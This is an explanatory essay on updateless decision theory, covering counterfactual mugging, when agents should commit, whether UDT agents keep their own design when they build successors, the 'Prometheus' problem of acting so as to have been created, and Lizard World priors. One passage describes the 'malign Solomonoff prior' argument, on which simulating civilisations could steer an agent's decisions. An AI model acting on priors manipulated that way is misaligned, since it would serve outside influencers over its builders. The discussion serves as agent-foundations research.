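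The agent can still break its earlier self's promise if the causal effects of an act turn out to be far larger than that self expected when it made the promise. Diffractor also adds a correction for cases where waiting does harm. For example, an opponent may be able to see a commitment made today but be too simple to foresee what the later self would choose, so an early commitment can influence the opponent in a way that a later choice can't. The agent may also expect its later self to misjudge the effects of its acts.

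In the weekly game, this approach gives a different answer from Eventual Learning. Each time Omega returns, the latest self that didn't know how the coin fell is still the one before the first visit. So the agent asks that same self every week and pays again, unless the cost has grown beyond anything that self had considered. If a new coin were flipped each week, the agent would ask a more recent self each time, one that knew more about Omega's record.

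The approach fits Nesov's original problem less well, because no earlier self in that problem had both an opinion about paying and the chance to commit. Diffractor also has not published a full procedure. The series was meant to have ten posts, with an algorithm in the eighth, but the Alignment Forum lists only five.

### Why an earlier self would object

Moving the start forward brings back the problem that updatelessness was meant to remove. Before the toss, the agent that pays for 52 weeks and then stops values a payment in week 53 at $4,950, ignoring discounting, and can foresee that it will refuse. It would give up $1,000 to make itself pay that week, and the same is true for every later week. Whenever the agent uses evidence that its earlier self wanted it to ignore, the earlier self has a reason to prevent it.

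Demski imagines a Bayesian who objects to learning conditions. This critic argues that an updateless agent accepts a loss in one course of events only when its prior shows a larger gain in another, and that a learning condition eventually makes the agent ignore this good reason.

A commenter on *In Defense of Anthropically Updating EDT* adds that the earlier self can make itself updateless without knowing which policy it wants. It may expect its later self to have more computing power, and so prefer to let the later self work out what being updateless requires. The commenter concludes that most agents at most times will be descended from agents that made themselves updateless, or will have been updateless from the outset.

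An agent can update without provoking the objection if it keeps a record of what the evidence would otherwise make it ignore. The *UDT1.01* series describes a rule of this kind from Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which agents plan for the worst of a set of possible environments. After an observation, the agent revises its forecast of what comes next as usual, but it also keeps the prior probability of that observation and the part of its expected utility that came from the cases where it observes something else. After tails in counterfactual mugging, the probability is 0.5, and the expected utility from heads is 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000 if Omega predicted that the agent would pay. Paying is then worth 0.5 × (−$100) + $5,000 = $4,950, just as it was before the toss. But this agent never drops these figures, as an agent under Eventual Learning eventually does, so its starting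 point hasn't moved and it would pay every week for ever.

Demski answers the critic that a reason based on the prior isn't necessarily a good reason, because a gain in another course of events justifies a loss in this one only if the prior describes the possibilities well. The critic replies that an agent must trust its own prior. Demski points out that Alice can believe that Bob's beliefs, or her own future ones, are more accurate than her present ones without knowing what they are. The critic accepts this but says that Alice can treat those beliefs as evidence when she learns them, without changing her prior. Demski doubts that an agent can always do this, because it may be too small to model in advance every set of beliefs it might come to hold.

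*Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* answers the objection differently. Like Armstrong, it finds no strong reason for an agent to undo past updates. Builders usually know more than a newly built agent, so they should want it to keep updating at least until it knows what they know. The essay tentatively advises people who want to be updateless to start from fairly recent beliefs, perhaps everything they know now.

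On this advice, the starting point moves forward until the agent commits, and then stays fixed. An agent that commits after learning that Omega's coin fell tails will refuse every weekly request about that coin. The builders, who make the decision, approve of the delay, although no agent's earlier self does.

### Would an updateless agent leave itself alone?

The objection counts against learning only if an updateless agent would do better on the same test. Researchers call a property "tiling" if an agent that has it will choose successors that also have it. Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* equates this with reflective consistency. If UDT tiles and no form of updating does, that is a substantial point in favour of a fixed start.

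In August 2024 Demski replied that he knew of no theorem showing that UDT tiles, so its stability was only a conjecture. He also doubted the conjecture for agents with broad priors. People can see that UDT has a problem with learning, so a rational agent should be able to see it too. An agent that starts out knowing very little will probably change itself out of ignorance.

Early work on tiling concerned agents that act only on what they can prove. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true, so such an agent has trouble trusting a successor that reasons as it does. Armstrong noted that agents who reason with probabilities avoid this problem, but gave no positive result. *Seeking Collaborators* mentions a limited positive result for agents that use logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical claims before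 anyone has proved or refuted them.

Demski himself supplied part of the missing theorem in *Understanding Trust* (March 2025), where he, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport sketch basic tiling results for several versions of UDT. According to *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a paper on a personal website that tries to extend their work, the main theorem is that an agent using UDT1.0 has no strict preference for modifying itself if its prior is coherent and it is logically omniscient.

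His 2024 reply is therefore out of date as it stands, but the theorem's conditions limit how much it helps his critic. A logically omniscient agent already knows everything that follows from what it knows, so it never discovers by thinking that its acts have effects it had missed. The UDT1.01 series was written for agents that do make such discoveries. A coherent prior can also be bad, so an agent might meet the theorem's conditions, see no reason to change itself, and pay Omega for ever because of a probability it should never have assigned.

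A commenter on Demski's essay thought the conjecture was probably false for a different reason. The argument comes from Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* and concerns an evidential agent choosing its successor.

Alice and Bob will each build an agent to play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which either agent can pay $1 to send the other's builder $10. Alice can build an agent that always defects, or an updateless evidential agent that judges its acts by her prior. Bob has the same options, and Alice thinks he is 50 per cent likely to build the updateless one. If both build updateless agents, the two agents will almost certainly act alike. Neither side can observe or predict the other, and Alice thinks her choice of agent is no evidence about what Bob or his agent will do.

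If Alice builds the updateless agent, it will cooperate. It sees its own choice as evidence about its counterpart's, so it values cooperating at −$1 + 0.5 × $10 = $4 and defecting at about nothing. But Alice is choosing what to build. If q is the probability that Bob's agent cooperates, she expects $10q − $1 from the updateless agent and $10q from the machine that defects, so she builds the machine.

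Finnveden concludes that an evidential agent wants its successor to act on the correlations the agent had when it chose, not on the successor's own. This qualifies the earlier argument that an updateful agent would turn itself into an updateless one. The probability of an outcome given that the agent adopts a policy can differ from the probability of the same outcome given that the agent later carries out the policy.

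The commenter extended this to agents that are already updateless. Even if such an agent keeps one prior all its life, it makes a separate choice at each moment, and under that prior its later choice may correlate with things that its earlier choice doesn't. The earlier self then has a reason to stop the later one from acting on those correlations.

Demski replied that tiling results always depend on assumptions. To exclude the counterexample, he would assume that an act has the same correlations as an earlier self-modification that forces the agent to perform it. He called this a big assumption but expected a defence of UDT to need it. His reason was that UDT is meant for environments that respond to an agent's policy and not to how the agent arrived at it. The commenter doubted that the assumption would usually hold in practice. A person who programs an AI to take some action probably decides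 much as other people do, but a superintelligence considering the same action a thousand years later might have far more in common with other superintelligences.

If the commenter is right, we can no longer claim that UDT is uniquely stable. But learning would still put an agent in conflict with its earlier selves. The agent that stops paying after a year has a past self that wanted it to continue, whether or not an updateless agent would also have wanted to change itself.

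### Safe updates and harmful ones

Demski hopes to find a condition that determines which evidence an agent should update on. One candidate is that the evidence is about which prior is correct. He imagines a machine that has narrowed human beliefs down to two possible priors and will later be able to tell which is right. Its builders would want it to update on the answer, and he thinks people are in a similar position with their own priors.

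Martín Soto, whose essay *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* questions how much updatelessness helps agents coordinate, doubted in the comments that any such condition could work in general. An agent that updates can fall into traps, where learning something leaves it worse off, but one that never updates stays bound to its prior. Soto saw no way to identify a class of safe updates in advance, because another agent could punish any update, including one about which prior to endorse.

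To prove clean results, Demski was willing to assume that nobody does this, provided the theory still behaves tolerably when somebody does. In the weekly game, he would accept some of Omega's requests and refuse the rest. Soto answered that the agent must still choose between the benefit of committing and the benefit of learning for each request, so accepting some and refusing others doesn't remove the conflict. Demski said the two views were compatible, since his concerned what an agent could achieve over many requests.

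Both points hold for the agent that pays for a year. It gets some of the benefit of committing and some of the benefit of learning, but never both from the same request. Soto suggests giving up the search for a general answer and studying which updates are safe for creatures like us in our environment, even if that work is messier. Demski defended general theory as something that starts from simplifying assumptions and relaxes them over time. According to his profile at MATS, a research mentoring programme (MATS's *Abram Demski*), he has since given lower priority to combining UDT with learning, and now works on when one updateful reasoner should trust another.

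## Whether an agent should act so as to have been created

Suppose someone created an agent because of what they expected it to do, and the agent could now gain by doing something else. Which policy is best then depends on whether the agent evaluates policies from a point before its creation or from the moment of its creation. Only the earlier evaluation includes how likely the agent was to exist under each policy.

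### The Prometheus problem

*You're in Newcomb's Box* (HonoreDB, LessWrong, 2011) describes a thought experiment in which Omega shows you two boxes, each holding $100. You can take both or only Box B, and nothing else depends on your choice. But Omega also tells you that a being called Prometheus created you. Prometheus had a large set of blueprints for human embryos and guessed what each would grow up to do in this situation. He created only the people he expected to take Box B alone. His guesses were very good, though not perfect.

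Let q be the probability that Prometheus judges a blueprint correctly, and let v be what existing is worth to the agent in dollars, with never existing counted as zero. Judged from before creation, the two policies are worth:

take one box: q(v + 100)

take both: (1 − q)(v + 200)

If q is 0.95 and v is $1,000,000, taking one box is worth $950,095 and taking both is worth $50,010. If the agent evaluates the choice after its creation, it certainly exists, so v is the same either way and the choice is between $100 and $200.

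When v is $1,000,000, the earlier start favours one box even if Prometheus's accuracy is only 50.0025 per cent. It can also favour one box when the agent doesn't value existing for its own sake (v is zero). With q at 0.95, one box is then worth $95 and both are worth $10, because an agent that never exists collects no money. Only an agent whose life is bad for it, with v below about −$94, should take both boxes, since Prometheus would then probably not have made it.

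One commenter argued that taking both boxes is the winning choice, because both kinds of people exist, and those who take both get $200 while those who take one get $100. Suppose Prometheus looks at 1,000 blueprints of each kind, and creates 950 of the people who take one box and 50 of those who take both. Taking both still wins by $200 to $100 when averaged over the people who exist, but taking one wins by $95 to $10 when averaged over blueprints, even if existing counts for nothing. In Newcomb's problem, people who favour one box can point to all the players who took both and left with $1,000. Here, most of the people who would have taken both were never created, and we have to decide whether to count them.

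### When someone else would have existed

Another commenter suggested that an impartial agent wouldn't mind never having existed, because presumably someone else would have been alive and happy instead. To see how this changes the result, suppose that whenever Prometheus rejects the agent's blueprint, he creates another person, who will take one box, and that the agent values that person's life and money exactly as much as its own.

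| Where the agent judges from | Take one box | Take both |
|---|---|---|
| Before creation, with nobody to replace it | $950,095 | $50,010 |
| Before creation, with a replacement it values equally | $1,000,100 | $1,000,105 |
| After creation | $1,000,100 | $1,000,200 |

In the middle row, one life worth $1,000,000 exists whatever the agent's policy, so only the money matters. Taking both boxes gains $100 in the 5 per cent of cases where Prometheus makes a mistake. The best policy is now the same from the earliest start as from the later one.

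But this agreement depends on two conditions. First, the agent must value the other person's life and money at about 99.9994 per cent of its own or more. Otherwise it should go back to taking one box, because much more is at stake in who exists than in the boxes. Second, the replacement must be someone Prometheus would not have created anyway. If he leaves the blueprint in a drawer, as in the original story, the world has one person fewer. A commenter concluded that total utilitarians, who want the largest sum of wellbeing, should take one box and average utilitarians should take both. That seems right if the agent's life would be about as good as everyone else's, since adding it would raise the total and leave the average nearly unchanged.

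Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, describes a case where even a selfish agent has to decide how to value whoever might have existed in its place. If a fair coin lands heads, a machine creates either Sleeping Beauty or Snow White, with equal probability. If it lands tails, the machine creates both, in separate rooms. The two are identical apart from their names. Each person created can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails.

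Armstrong uses the probabilities an outsider would give, so from Beauty's point of view there is a one-in-four chance of a world that contains only Snow White. If that world is worth nothing to Beauty, buying the coupon for £x is worth −x/4 + (1 − x)/2, so she should buy at any price below about 67p. If she cares about whichever of them exists after heads, buying is worth −x/2 + (1 − x)/2, so she should pay no more than 50p. Armstrong counts both attitudes as kinds of selfishness.

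John Rawls asked people to choose principles of justice from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing who they would turn out to be. In a footnote, Armstrong says it is unclear whether such a veil can extend to not knowing that one exists.

### What a creator could demand

Prometheus asks for only $100, but the calculation also supports much larger demands. Suppose that doing what the creator wants costs the agent c. The creator makes the agent with probability a if it would comply and b if it wouldn't. From before creation, complying is better when a(v − c) is greater than bv, or:

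c < v × (1 − b/a)

If a is 0.95, b is 0.05 and v is $1,000,000, the agent should give up to $947,368 of the value of its life.

The commenter Aris Katsaris proposed a harsher version of the game. People can choose between a horrible self-mutilation and $1,000,000, and Prometheus creates only those he expects to mutilate themselves. Suppose he is right 99.99 per cent of the time and an unharmed life is again worth $1,000,000. Judged from before creation, a policy of taking the money is worth 0.0001 × $2,000,000 = $200. The agent should therefore mutilate itself if its remaining life would be worth more than about $200. Katsaris would take the money. He accepts that about 10,000 people will mutilate themselves for every one who chooses as he does, but he already knows that he is someone who takes the money.

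Katsaris also gave examples with human parents. In one, your mother had you because she was 99.9 per cent certain that you would support the Boston Celtics, and Katsaris asked whether you must support them even if you hate both her and the team. In another, your parents had you because they were equally certain that you would become a violent jihadist, but they have since become atheists. Katsaris called it insane to think that you would owe them this.

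HonoreDB thought these cases might have made a better essay than the one about evolution described below. Some parents surely have well-founded expectations about their children, and some of those expectations are repugnant. HonoreDB added, apparently half in jest, that the argument suggests a way to build an AI that wants to fulfil its creators' intentions.

Someone who accepts the earliest start can refuse some of these demands. What the agent gives up by complying, c, includes everything it cares about, so if it cares about other people, it won't kill them to make its own existence more likely unless it values existing more than their lives. A life spent obeying a sufficiently horrible demand may also be worse than never existing. And most parents are bad at predicting whether their child would comply, which limits how much the child should give up. If your parents would have had you with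 probability 51 per cent given that you would comply, and 49 per cent given that you wouldn't, you should give up at most about 4 per cent of the value of your life.

A commenter offered deterrence as another reason to refuse. If children never comply with evil conditions, parents have no reason to set them. This is similar to refusing blackmail, but it works only if the parents would still have a child after seeing that the condition was useless. If they would rather have no child than a disobedient one, a child who would refuse is never born.

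None of this helps in Katsaris's game with Prometheus, where the forecaster is excellent, the harm falls only on the agent, and its remaining life may still be worth living. A defender of the earliest start has to accept the mutilation or change what the agent values. HonoreDB agrees that the argument calls for sacrifices, but points out that it calls for unlimited obedience only if never having existed is infinitely bad.

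### Evolution as the creator

The first half of HonoreDB's essay presents the Prometheus problem, and the second half applies it to real people. The essay calls natural selection Azathoth, after a god in H. P. Lovecraft's stories. We say that a knife has a handle so that people can hold it, even though the holding comes later, because someone designed the knife with that use in mind. In a similar sense, people have eyebrows because eyebrows keep rain and sweat out of their eyes.

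HonoreDB argues that people who take one box in Newcomb's problem should also give some weight to reproducing as much as possible, even where that would mean cheating, rape or murder. They already think that the million dollars is in the box because they will leave the $1,000 behind. By the same reasoning, they exist because they will have many children. HonoreDB doesn't recommend acting this way and asks readers to refute the argument.

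Many of them replied that evolution does not model anyone. Prometheus considered what each person would do, whereas natural selection only leaves more descendants of the organisms that reproduced. One commenter pointed out that having no children doesn't make a person less likely to have existed.

HonoreDB wasn't convinced that the creator has to model the agent. Suppose Omega makes no prediction in Newcomb's problem. It finds the past player who most resembles you and puts $1,000,000 in the box if that player took one box. If the resemblance is close enough, you should still take one box.

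A commenter tried to answer this with numbers. Suppose you have a 95 per cent chance of choosing as your parents did. If you knew nothing else, your choice would be good evidence about theirs. But you exist, so you know that they had children, and the probability of that is 1 whatever you choose. The commenter concludes that you can do as you like. The 95 per cent figure plays no part in this conclusion, so the argument doesn't depend on how poorly evolution predicts, as it may appear to. The result comes from conditioning on your existence, which an agent with the earliest start refuses to do when ranking policies. The same reasoning would also excuse someone from Prometheus's demand.

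The reply works better without that step. From the standpoint before your birth, what matters is how much more likely your ancestors were to have children if you follow one policy rather than another. One commenter argued that your decision is almost no evidence about your ancestors' decisions if it depends on considerations they never thought of. Another, who defended UDT in the same discussion, guessed that it recommends the same choices about having children as standard decision theory, because the logical correlations between ordinary people are probably low, though the commenter didn't know how to calculate them. If the correlations are low, a and b in the formula above are nearly equal, and the agent should sacrifice almost nothing.

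This version keeps the earliest start and removes most of the repugnant advice, but it depends on facts about human history. A commenter described a planet where conditions hardly change for an enormous number of generations. The environment resets every few generations and only spores survive, so nobody can leave messages or develop technology. Someone living there could expect many ancestors to have reasoned exactly as they do, and the commenter would take the argument seriously in that position. Our descendants might come closer to that position. If many generations had children because they mistakenly accepted HonoreDB's argument, later people might have a reason to accept it too.

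### Genes and the smoking lesion

Other commenters thought evolution resembles a different puzzle, the smoking lesion, in which a lesion makes people want to smoke and also gives them cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. Smokers get cancer more often than other people, yet someone who enjoys smoking has no reason to stop, because stopping would not remove the lesion.

One of them matched the evolution case to the smoking lesion problem point by point. Acting virtuously against one's evolved drives corresponds to smoking, and the genes that favour virtue, which made their carrier less likely to be born, correspond to the lesion. If you should smoke in the lesion problem, you should act virtuously in the evolution case. On this view, any theory that recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the lesion problem also handles the evolution case.

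The objection was that the answer depends on how the genes work. If they only produce an urge, your decision gives no further evidence about them once you have felt the urge. But if they shape the whole process by which you decide, your decision is connected to whether your ancestors reproduced, just as it is connected to the money in Newcomb's problem. HonoreDB's argument needs the second kind of gene. A gene that led people to decide against having children would have led your ancestors to make the same decision.

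Human genes seem closer to the first kind. They affect sex drive and attachment to children, but it is hard to see how they could control what someone concludes after reading about decision theory. One commenter noted that they don't even determine whether people use contraception, so people can follow their instincts without having the children those instincts once produced.

The comparison therefore gives a second way to keep the earliest start while ignoring evolution. It requires a theory that distinguishes real dependence on the agent's decision from correlation, as Yudkowsky and Soares want functional decision theory to do. An agent would still have to meet Prometheus's demand, because Prometheus predicted the choice itself.

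### Schwarz's father

A creator's choice can also depend on the agent's decision without the creator having predicted anything. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz describes a man deciding whether to have a child, which he knows would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If that theory had recommended against having children, there is a significant probability that he wouldn't exist, and he values existing highly, even miserably. Schwarz concludes that functional decision theory tells him to have the child. In his position, an agent who follows causal decision theory stays childless and has a much better life.

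How probable his non-existence must be before the man should have the child depends on how he values the two lives. Suppose a childless life is worth 100 to him, a miserable one 60, and never existing 0. Let p be the probability that he would never have existed if the theory recommended against having children, and assume he would certainly have existed if it recommended having them. Staying childless is then worth 100(1 − p), so he should have the child if p is above 40 per cent. If a miserable life is worth only 10, p has to be above 90 per cent.

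Readers objected that the story is impossible. If the father's own existence didn't depend on the theory, he had no reason to accept a miserable life, so he would have followed the theory by staying childless. If it did depend on the theory, the same question arises about the grandfather and each earlier ancestor. There must be a first ancestor who would have had no children, so nobody in the family exists.

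Schwarz answered that he had never meant the case to be deterministic. He had also said only that the man has reason to believe his father faced the same choice, not that the father did. This is a good answer because the theory bases its recommendations on the agent's beliefs. An ancestor who wrongly believed that his own father had followed the theory would have had a child for the same reason, and his descendants could then be right about their fathers.

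Another reader thought the comparison between theories was unfair because a causal agent chooses between a good life and a miserable one, while an agent using functional decision theory chooses between a miserable life and no life. But this describes the second agent's options correctly only if it is still undecided whether he will exist. Someone who takes his existence as given would say that both agents have the same two options and that the second chooses the worse one.

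The replies about evolution don't help here. The father's decision matters because he reasoned as his son does, so it makes no difference that he had no model of his son. This shared reasoning links their decisions, whereas the link in the smoking lesion is only an urge. To stay childless, the son must either care less about having existed or take his existence as given.

### Taking existence as given

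The most common reply to Prometheus was of this last kind. The agent exists and will not vanish if it takes both boxes, so its choice would only show that Prometheus had made a mistake.

HonoreDB's defenders compared this to the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem. An agent that sees $1,000,000 in the large box is as sure of the money as it is of its own existence. If certainty justifies taking both boxes from Prometheus, they argued, it also justifies taking the $1,000 next to the full box, and agents that do this usually find the large box empty.

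Someone who extends an agent's commitments back only to its first moment can still treat the two cases differently. An agent that takes non-causal correlations into account could have committed itself before it looked into the boxes, but not before it existed. It can therefore leave the $1,000 and still take both of Prometheus's boxes. Armstrong's point that insurance against never having existed always comes too late also applies here.

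The two cases also differ in whether anyone loses. An agent that finds the large box empty exists to regret it, but when Prometheus leaves a blueprint unused, nobody is worse off. As one commenter put it, only existing people can be rewarded or punished.

One argument for acting so as to have been created is that one's own existence is unusual evidence. Before a fair coin lands, an agent expects to end up certain of heads half the time and certain of tails half the time, which averages out to the probability it started with. Updates on one's own existence can't average out this way, because nobody ever learns that they don't exist. One commenter concluded that such updates can't make sense in aggregate, and that people who value existing should take one box from Prometheus. The argument does show that existence is unlike a coin toss. But someone who thinks commitments should start at birth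 can use the same difference in their favour, since a policy has no actions to specify in a world where the agent doesn't exist.

One commenter hoped to take both boxes without giving up UDT, and proposed adding up utility only over worlds in which some copy of the agent faces the decision. People whom Prometheus never created face no decision, so the agent can ignore them. The commenter was not sure that this was the right reading of UDT. The proposal would also remove the only reason to pay in counterfactual mugging, because the agent that receives $10,000 after heads never faces a request for money and would be left out of the sum. Counting every world in which the agent exists would preserve the reason to pay, but it amounts to moving the starting point to the agent's first moment.

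Some commenters granted that the argument would make more sense if Prometheus predicted people by running conscious simulations of them, though two said they would still take both boxes. The agent could then be one of the simulations, and taking both boxes could mean the real person never comes to exist. If the agent cares about that, it has a reason to take one box even though it is certain it exists in some form. This reason also holds under the later start, because the agent is uncertain about its present situation. It doesn't apply to evolution, which runs no simulations.

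Taking existence as given thus answers Prometheus, the parents and Schwarz's case all at once, but it does so by abandoning the earliest start.

### Bob and his opposite

People who keep the earliest starting point can also reply that demands from different possible creators may cancel out. "Creating Bob the Jerk", a puzzle posted on LessWrong in June 2012, is a good test of this reply. Omega gives the agent a machine that can create Bob, an unpleasant person who would make the agent's life worse. If Bob had existed first and had the machine, he would have created the agent if and only if he expected the agent to create him.

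Suppose that Prometheus drew up plans for both the agent and Bob and tossed a fair coin to decide which to create, so that the two were equally likely. The agent's life is worth 100 without Bob and 70 with him. Evaluated before the toss, a policy of creating Bob is worth 70, because the agent exists however the coin lands. A policy of refusing is worth only 50. The agent should therefore create Bob whenever he would reduce the value of its life by less than half. Once it knows that it came first, refusing is worth 100 and creating him 70.

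This version works without Bob. Prometheus could set up a counterfactual mugging with existence as the prize by saying that he would have created the agent after tails only if he expected it to hand over $100 after heads.

Without the coin, Bob may be much less likely than the agent to come first. A description of someone who would create this particular agent has to include a description of the agent, so a prior that favours short descriptions gives Bob less weight. If the agent was 1,000 times more likely to come first, it should create Bob only if he would spoil less than about 0.1 per cent of its life.

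We can also imagine an opposite Bob, who would have created the agent only if he expected it to refuse to create Bob. Another creator might make only people it expects to take both of Prometheus's boxes. If this creator predicts as accurately as Prometheus and is equally likely under the agent's prior, both policies give the agent the same chance of existing, so it should take both boxes for the extra $100. If the prior instead favours Prometheus by 60 per cent to 40, the agent exists with probability 59 per cent if it would take one box and 41 per cent if it would take both. It should then take one box even if it gives up as much as 30 per cent of the value of its life by doing so.

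This reply keeps the earliest starting point, but it depends on an unusual kind of creator. A policy can give different answers to different stories. The agent can take one box if Omega says that Prometheus wanted people who take one, and both boxes if Omega says that some other creator wanted people who take both. So the opposite creator exactly offsets Prometheus only if it chose people by what they would do on hearing about Prometheus, in a world where Prometheus didn't make them. It is hard to see why such creators should be as likely as ones who care how people will behave in the situations they will actually face.

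An agent with the earliest start ranks its policies by the weights it gave to possible creators before it had heard anything. It does this even if Omega tells it that Prometheus was the creator and it believes Omega completely.

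## Whether a prior formed before experience can be trusted

If an agent's commitments reach back to before it existed, it has to set its whole prior without evidence, not just the weights it gives to its possible creators. The further back the commitments reach, the less information the prior contains and the longer its mistakes can do harm.

Wyeth says that priors are just mistaken beliefs unless they capture something about reality. Mistaken beliefs can trap any agent. For example, an agent that wrongly believes opening a certain door will kill it never opens the door, so it never learns otherwise. But Wyeth expects agents with reasonable priors to reach agreement in practice, so their starting points usually don't matter much. He thinks an updateless agent can't rely on this, because it may follow a poor policy forever based on a belief that experience has since corrected. He isn't sure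 that any class of priors is safe for such an agent, short of near-perfect knowledge of our universe. He adds that people can miss the danger when they think about policies in the abstract, and that he would not build a robot that way.

Many early mistakes do an updateless agent no lasting harm. An agent with a bad first estimate of the balls in Dai's urn still corrects it draw by draw, because each answer affects only the score for that draw. Mistakes last when the agent believes that its actions in one possible world affect what happens in another. The weight it first gave the other world then keeps influencing its choices, even after it learns that it isn't in that world.

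### Lizard World

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes an agent whose prior gives it an even chance of ending up on Earth or in Lizard World. The lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake, and they richly reward an agent whose policy matches an updateful agent's, including on Earth. (They make an exception for their own offer, which is itself a counterfactual mugging.) On Earth, Omega runs the usual counterfactual mugging with a coin flip.

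Let p be the prior probability of Lizard World and R the lizards' reward in dollars, and assume that an agent on Earth is certain to meet Omega. Judged before the agent knows where it is, the two policies are worth:

pay Omega: (1 − p) × $4,950

refuse: p × R

The agent refuses when pR is greater than (1 − p) × $4,950. The reward R therefore has to be above $4,950 if p is 0.5, and above $4,945,050 if p is 0.001. The lizards can offer less if Omega is rare. If an agent on Earth has only a 1 per cent chance of meeting Omega, the two thresholds fall to $49.50 and about $49,450.

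Now suppose the agent finds itself on Earth and spends fifty years confirming it. The calculation doesn't change, because p is the probability the agent assigned before it had any evidence. The table shows the case where p is 0.5 and R is $10,000.

| What the agent knows at the starting point | Pay Omega | Refuse Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the planet nor the coin's result | +$2,475 | +$5,000 |
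| It is on Earth, the coin's result is unknown | +$4,950 | $0 |
| It is on Earth, the coin fell tails | −$100 | $0 |

The rows follow the same pattern as in the earlier example of the box that might hold No-mega. There, 40 per cent was the real chance of finding No-mega, but here 50 per cent is only what the agent happened to believe at the start. If the two worlds really were equally likely, refusing would be a sensible trade by updateless standards.

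Demski thinks the problem will be common, since the broad prior an agent needs for learning includes many strange worlds. When people say that an updateless agent pays in counterfactual mugging, they assume that nothing else in its prior would sway it. In his later entry on open-minded updatelessness, Demski similarly says that UDT works well in well-defined problems that have high probability in the prior.

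### A god who forbids apples

A commenter on the essay asked whether updateful agents have the same problem. Such an agent might start out fairly confident that a god who otherwise never intervenes will reward people after death for not eating apples. It would then avoid apples all its life. The commenter thought a reasonable prior would give such gods little weight, which would solve the problem for both kinds of agent.

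Demski replied that UDT has both the god problem and the lizard problem, and that the lizard problem is harder. An updateful agent has three defences against a strange god. Evidence can lower the god's probability, a preference for simple hypotheses can keep it low from the start, and a teacher can correct the agent's estimates of its options' value. Demski argued that none of these solves the Lizard World problem for an updateless agent.

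On the first defence, an updateless agent can use evidence about the apple god as well as an agent that updates. Suppose the agent that updates gives the god a prior probability of 10 per cent and thinks that such a god would leave a visible sign with probability 90 per cent. If no sign appears, the god's probability falls to 0.01/0.91, or about 1.1 per cent. The updateless agent can make the same use of this evidence by adopting a policy of eating apples unless it sees a sign, because the god rewards only what people do in the world where it exists. If the god never leaves signs, evidence helps neither agent, so the commenter was right that they share this problem.

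An updateful agent that knows it is on Earth gives Lizard World a probability of zero and ignores the lizards. An updateless agent also knows it is on Earth, but it refuses Omega for the sake of a reward that it could only have received in Lizard World.

Another commenter objected that the lizards affect the agent only if they outweigh "anti-lizards", opposite creatures who would reward agents for paying Omega. Demski admitted that he had overstated his case but doubted that everything would cancel out. The lizards can still influence the agent when the two probabilities are fairly close. If lizards have a probability of 0.001 and anti-lizards offering the same reward have a probability of 0.0009, the agent refuses to pay when the reward is above about $49.4 million, roughly ten times the threshold without anti-lizards.

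### Giving simple worlds more weight

One could try to keep Lizard World's prior probability low by preferring simple hypotheses. Solomonoff induction, a formal version of this idea, treats each hypothesis as a program that might have produced everything the agent observes, and gives an n-bit program a prior weight proportional to 2⁻ⁿ. If Lizard World takes k more bits to describe than Earth, the lizards have to offer more than $4,950 × 2ᵏ. Ten extra bits raise the threshold to $5,068,800, and twenty raise it to about $5.2 billion.

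Demski doesn't expect this to exclude the lizards. Their world may be fairly simple to describe if they reward behaviour in many worlds and the description doesn't have to single out Earth. He notes that if the utility they can offer is limited, spreading it over many worlds leaves less for each. A reward of $1,000,000 divided equally among 1,000 worlds gives the agent only $1,000 for refusing on Earth. But the lizards could reward only agents that refuse everywhere, and a single payment on Earth would then forfeit the whole $1,000,000. If there is no limit, the promised reward can also grow much faster than the description, since writing 10¹⁰⁰ takes only a few more symbols than writing 10.

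The weights also depend on the programming language. David Matolcsi's *Probabilities are not the right concept* (2026) points out that in a sufficiently strange language, a very short program could describe the laws of physics plus Bigfoot standing in the next room. Defenders of Solomonoff induction reply that changing the language changes each probability by at most a constant factor, which enough evidence will overcome. Matolcsi thinks this is little help to someone who has limited evidence and must decide whether to go next door.

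Observations can't correct the prior of an updateless agent facing the lizards. Suppose a change of language makes the description of Lizard World 20 bits shorter relative to Earth's. An updateful agent could make up for this with 20 independent observations that are each twice as likely on Earth as in Lizard World. For the updateless agent, the reward needed to make it refuse becomes about a million times smaller, and no observation will raise it again.

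Matolcsi also describes an argument, which he credits to Paul Christiano and others, that Solomonoff induction is "malign". A powerful civilisation could simulate many minds in situations like ours to influence the predictions of their copies outside the simulation. If even a few civilisations did this, simulated minds might greatly outnumber real ones, and an agent using the Solomonoff prior would have to take the simulators' wishes into account. This weakens the hope that strange worlds cancel out, because creatures that try to influence an agent have a shared reason to push it in particular directions, and there may be no equally strong group pushing the other way.

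### Using a prior closer to one's own

Demski has an imaginary critic recommend that people who build an updateless machine give it exactly their own prior. With a much broader prior, the machine would make sacrifices for worlds its builders don't believe in, and with a prior that contained too much information, it might turn down trades they would endorse. Using their own prior would deal with the lizards, because hardly anyone takes them seriously. But the builders would have to leave out the fact that a coin fell tails while keeping the fact that they live on Earth, so they would still face the problem of choosing a starting point when they decided which of their beliefs belong in the prior.

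Demski replies that people don't know precisely what their prior is. He thinks a machine's builders would want it to learn which of two candidate priors is right and to update on the answer. A commenter questioned whether this requires updating, since an updateless agent can get the benefit of learning without changing its prior. Suppose one envelope contains $100, opening the other costs $10,000, and a long computation can determine which is which. An updateless agent with enough time will run the computation and open the envelope with the $100. If it doesn't have time, it will leave both closed, because opening one at random is worth −$4,950 on average.

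Demski answered that this works only when each hypothesis specifies what should happen in its own world alone. It fails for hypotheses that also specify what should happen in other worlds, like the ones that led the machine in his rainbow example to ignore what people valued. The commenter couldn't see how a hypothesis about the envelopes could sensibly do this. Demski said his argument didn't require such hypotheses to make sense, because a broad prior contains a lot of nonsense that is hard to rule out without learning.

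Wyeth suggests a different kind of prior, constructed so that nearly all commitments look bad until the agent is intelligent. He doesn't know how to build one and would like to see it done. In a crude attempt, the builders could give probability one half to a world that fines agents $5,000 if their policy is to pay Omega before they turn ten. A policy of paying early is then worth 0.5 × $4,950 − 0.5 × $5,000 = −$25, so the agent refuses at first and starts paying when it turns ten.

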